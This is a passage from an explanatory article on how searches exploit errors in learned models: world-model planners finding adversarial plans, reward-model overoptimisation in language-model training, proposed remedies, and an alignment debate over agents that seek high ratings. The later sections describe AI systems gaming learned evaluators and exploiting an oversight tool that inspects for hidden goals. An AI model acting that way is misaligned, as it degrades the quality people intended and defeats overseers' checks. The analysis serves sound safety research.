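*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) sets a hard limit on the search, excluding any wing whose distance to its 20 nearest neighbours among the training designs exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. The designers then checked the selected wings with 60 further runs outside the training data.

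### Planning through a learned model of the environment

A world model is a network that predicts the state of an environment after a given action. A planner uses it to search for a sequence of actions with a good predicted outcome. The search varies the actions as an adversarial attack varies pixels, and it can exploit the model's errors in the same way.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) tested a gradient-based planner on a simulated chemical reactor controlled by three valves in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The resulting plan scored well under the learned model, but it broke the reactor's pressure limit in the simulator.

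They then compared two planners on a simulated running robot. One followed the gradient, and the other used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, fits a distribution to the best ones, and draws the next batch from it. CEM earned an average return of 10,955, while the gradient planner failed completely and drove the simulator into unstable states. On a simple pole-balancing task with few action dimensions, neither planner exploited the model.

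Their remedy uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded stretches of behaviour. It changes familiar behaviour very little, so the planner penalises unfamiliar plans by subtracting the size of the change from the predicted return. With this penalty the gradient planner reached 12,796 and CEM 12,967. CEM's gain is smaller than the spread between runs, but the penalty clearly rescued the gradient planner.

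CEM can fail too if it searches for long enough. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran it on published world models and executed its current plan after every round. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. Over 148 such problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

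They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven failed on 14% to 68% of the problems they had previously solved, and the other six failed on at most 8%.

Tian and colleagues could not find a reliable way to recognise the bad plans. Measuring how far the predicted final state lies from the training data did no better than guessing, because the search had already found actions whose predicted outcome looked normal. Keeping every action within the range of the training data helped in the two-room task but not in one where a robot arm moves a cube, because there the harm came from unusual combinations of ordinary actions.

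Their remedy uses a second small network, which takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from one to the other. If the estimate differs from the planned actions, the planner penalizes the plan. These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same place, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions.

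With this check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. The check only has to penalise bad plans more, on average, than the good plans they compete with.

The two-room result is limited evidence about world models in general, because some position labels in the published training data disagree with the images, and the bad plans exploited this mismatch. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82% success without the check. But the check also helped with the cube, where success rose from 70% to 81% when the planner could replan along the way.

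*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the world model instead. The method runs the planner, corrects the resulting trajectories and adds them to the training data. This requires access to the real environment or a good simulator.

Better data may never remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that is actually better. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. However, a single misranked pair is enough to meet this definition, and a search may never come across that pair. For a looser definition, the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation can't occur.

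### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when this training goes too far. Asking people often enough would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised answers against those models, and measured the true reward with the gold model.

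They optimised the learned score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. Both could over-optimise, meaning that the true reward rose at first and then fell while the learned score kept improving.

For reinforcement learning, the true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is gone at e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The formula gives no warning in advance, since estimating α and β takes measurements of the true reward.

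The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. They measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain.

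*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of preference dataset size. This gap matters because collecting more comparisons is the obvious way to improve a reward model.

Both studies use another network in place of human judgement. If the two networks share some errors, as image classifiers do when an attack on one also fools another, the real decline is larger than the measured one.

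### Gradients, samples and trained policies

Only gradient ascent on the input uses normal directions directly, because the gradient includes the slopes along them. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 normal directions, those slopes made up 91% of the gradient's squared length.

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers drawn from the language model, without computing that gradient. It fails when the scores of a few answers are far too high. Suppose the learned model scores ordinary answers exactly right, and their values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a score of 10 when its true value is −5.

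| Answers sampled | Chance that a flawed one is among them | Average learned score of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

This reproduces the rise and fall without any normal directions. It also shows why a reward model that judges 99.9% of answers correctly can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be dangerous to optimise against.

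Training a policy makes the rare answers common. The usual methods of reinforcement learning need only the scores of sampled answers, not the slope of the score with respect to the answer. If a penalty on KL divergence with strength b restrains the training, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/b), then rescales. In the example, the share of flawed answers grows from 0.1% to 12% at b = 2 and to 93% at b = 1. (A developer who trains a policy by differentiating through a world model is back to using input gradients.)

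CEM falls between following the gradient and choosing among a language model's samples. If it samples actions with equal random noise in every direction and the score is nearly linear, the best tenth of the samples lie on average 1.75 standard deviations from the mean along the gradient. Refitting to them therefore moves the search in roughly the direction of the gradient, including the part perpendicular to the data manifold. This helps to explain why planners that never compute a gradient can still find adversarial plans. A language model's samples are different because they are always text that the model might produce.

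Results from Design-Bench support the same conclusion. One of its methods, REINFORCE, trains a sampling distribution on the surrogate's scores without using input gradients. REINFORCE's best Ant body scored 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.29 from plain gradient ascent.

### What each remedy assumes

Penalizing distance from the data relies on the model being reliable near past inputs and on good new inputs lying there too. Trabucco and colleagues doubt that good designs lie so close, because the best ones are usually at the edge of the data. Designs close to good ones can also fail, as in the D'Kitty problem, where turning one leg slightly can ruin a good robot. What the penalty measures also matters, because the adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues found ended in states that looked familiar.

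Ensembles rely on separately trained models making different mistakes. Using the lowest of five predictions more than doubled the score on the drug molecule problem, but the result on the Ant problem was still worse than the best past design. Boney and colleagues' gradient planner failed even though its world model was an ensemble. Networks trained on the same data tend to share errors, and a strong search can find them.

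Making a model smoother assumes that the true value changes gradually as the input changes. That is reasonable for photographs, where a faint change doesn't turn a cat into a dog. But in chemistry, replacing one atom can change a molecule's properties completely, and a model smooth enough to resist the search would fail to predict such a change. Conservative training has a related weakness, because it also lowers the scores of new designs that really are better.

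The learned score can't show when to stop the search, so stopping early requires some true measurements. Tian and colleagues suggest executing the plans for about 50 trial problems. But even stopping at the best round would have given only 56% success in the two-room task, compared with 76% for the full search with their check. A short search avoids some of the errors but also misses improvements that a better score would have allowed.

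Only new measurements at the points the search finds can correct the model there, so they are the most dependable remedy where people can make them. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the other remedies. Conservative training was the best of them for robot bodies, but plain ascent did better than conservative training on superconductors.

### Agents that search for highly rated plans

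Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argue from such failures that nobody should build an agent in which one part searches only for plans that another part rates highly.

They argue that, with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, any learned evaluator will badly overrate some of the 10²⁰ possible plans. Choosing the highest-rated plan therefore tends to select an overrated one, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. A better evaluator has fewer weaknesses, but a more powerful search finds the remaining ones more reliably. The problem arises even for simple goals such as making diamonds, so it doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

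They compare a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants his mother to judge that he works hard. The two behave alike at first, but as the second child learns more about how his mother judges, he finds easier ways to earn her approval. On this view, an agent that searches for high ratings has the wrong goal from the start, even if the ratings are accurate on ordinary plans.

They propose instead an agent whose values guide its thinking directly. It might consider a handful of plans and choose the one that seems best, without searching for whatever would score highest. If it foresaw that a line of thought would deceive it about diamonds, it would have a reason to avoid that line of thought, because being deceived leads to fewer diamonds. The argument concerns how the finished agent makes decisions, and its proponents do not object to using ratings during training.

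One reply is that planning works, and no known safe substitute is as powerful. Developers who give it up may fall behind those who don't. On this view, researchers still have to learn how to plan safely when an imperfect evaluator scores the plans. The evaluator's scores also only have to be accurate for plans the agent can find.

A second reply is that the alternative only moves the error. Suppose people reward an agent for making diamonds but sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones. The agent may come to value pictures, and a capable agent would then fill the world with them. To its designers, it has exploited a mistake in their ratings, although it never searched for high ratings. Defenders of the proposal answer that values can be slightly wrong without disaster, and that such an agent has no reason to make the error larger. Critics doubt that a powerful agent's mistakes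 would stay small.

Others question whether considering fewer plans is safe. People don't consider every possible idea, yet they still fall for scams and talk themselves into strange ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would have many chances to do the same.

The experiments support part of each side. In the two-room task, searching longer for highly rated plans made the plans worse, as the argument predicts. But an addition to the evaluator that took little compute fixed most of the problem, and six of the thirteen combinations hardly needed fixing. The experiments used small systems with simple planners, so they can't show whether such fixes would still work with a far more capable search.

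The results on rewards support the second reply. Training a chatbot against a learned reward can make its answers worse, even if the chatbot does not search for highly rated answers when someone uses it. Changing how the trained agent makes decisions does not fix that problem.

According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, a learned helper in either design is most at risk when its output directly trains the main system, or when the main system understands its own situation well enough to exploit the helper. The risk is lower when the main system's training doesn't depend on the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the system for hidden goals. If developers then retrain the system until the tool finds nothing, they put the tool under the same pressure as a reward model.
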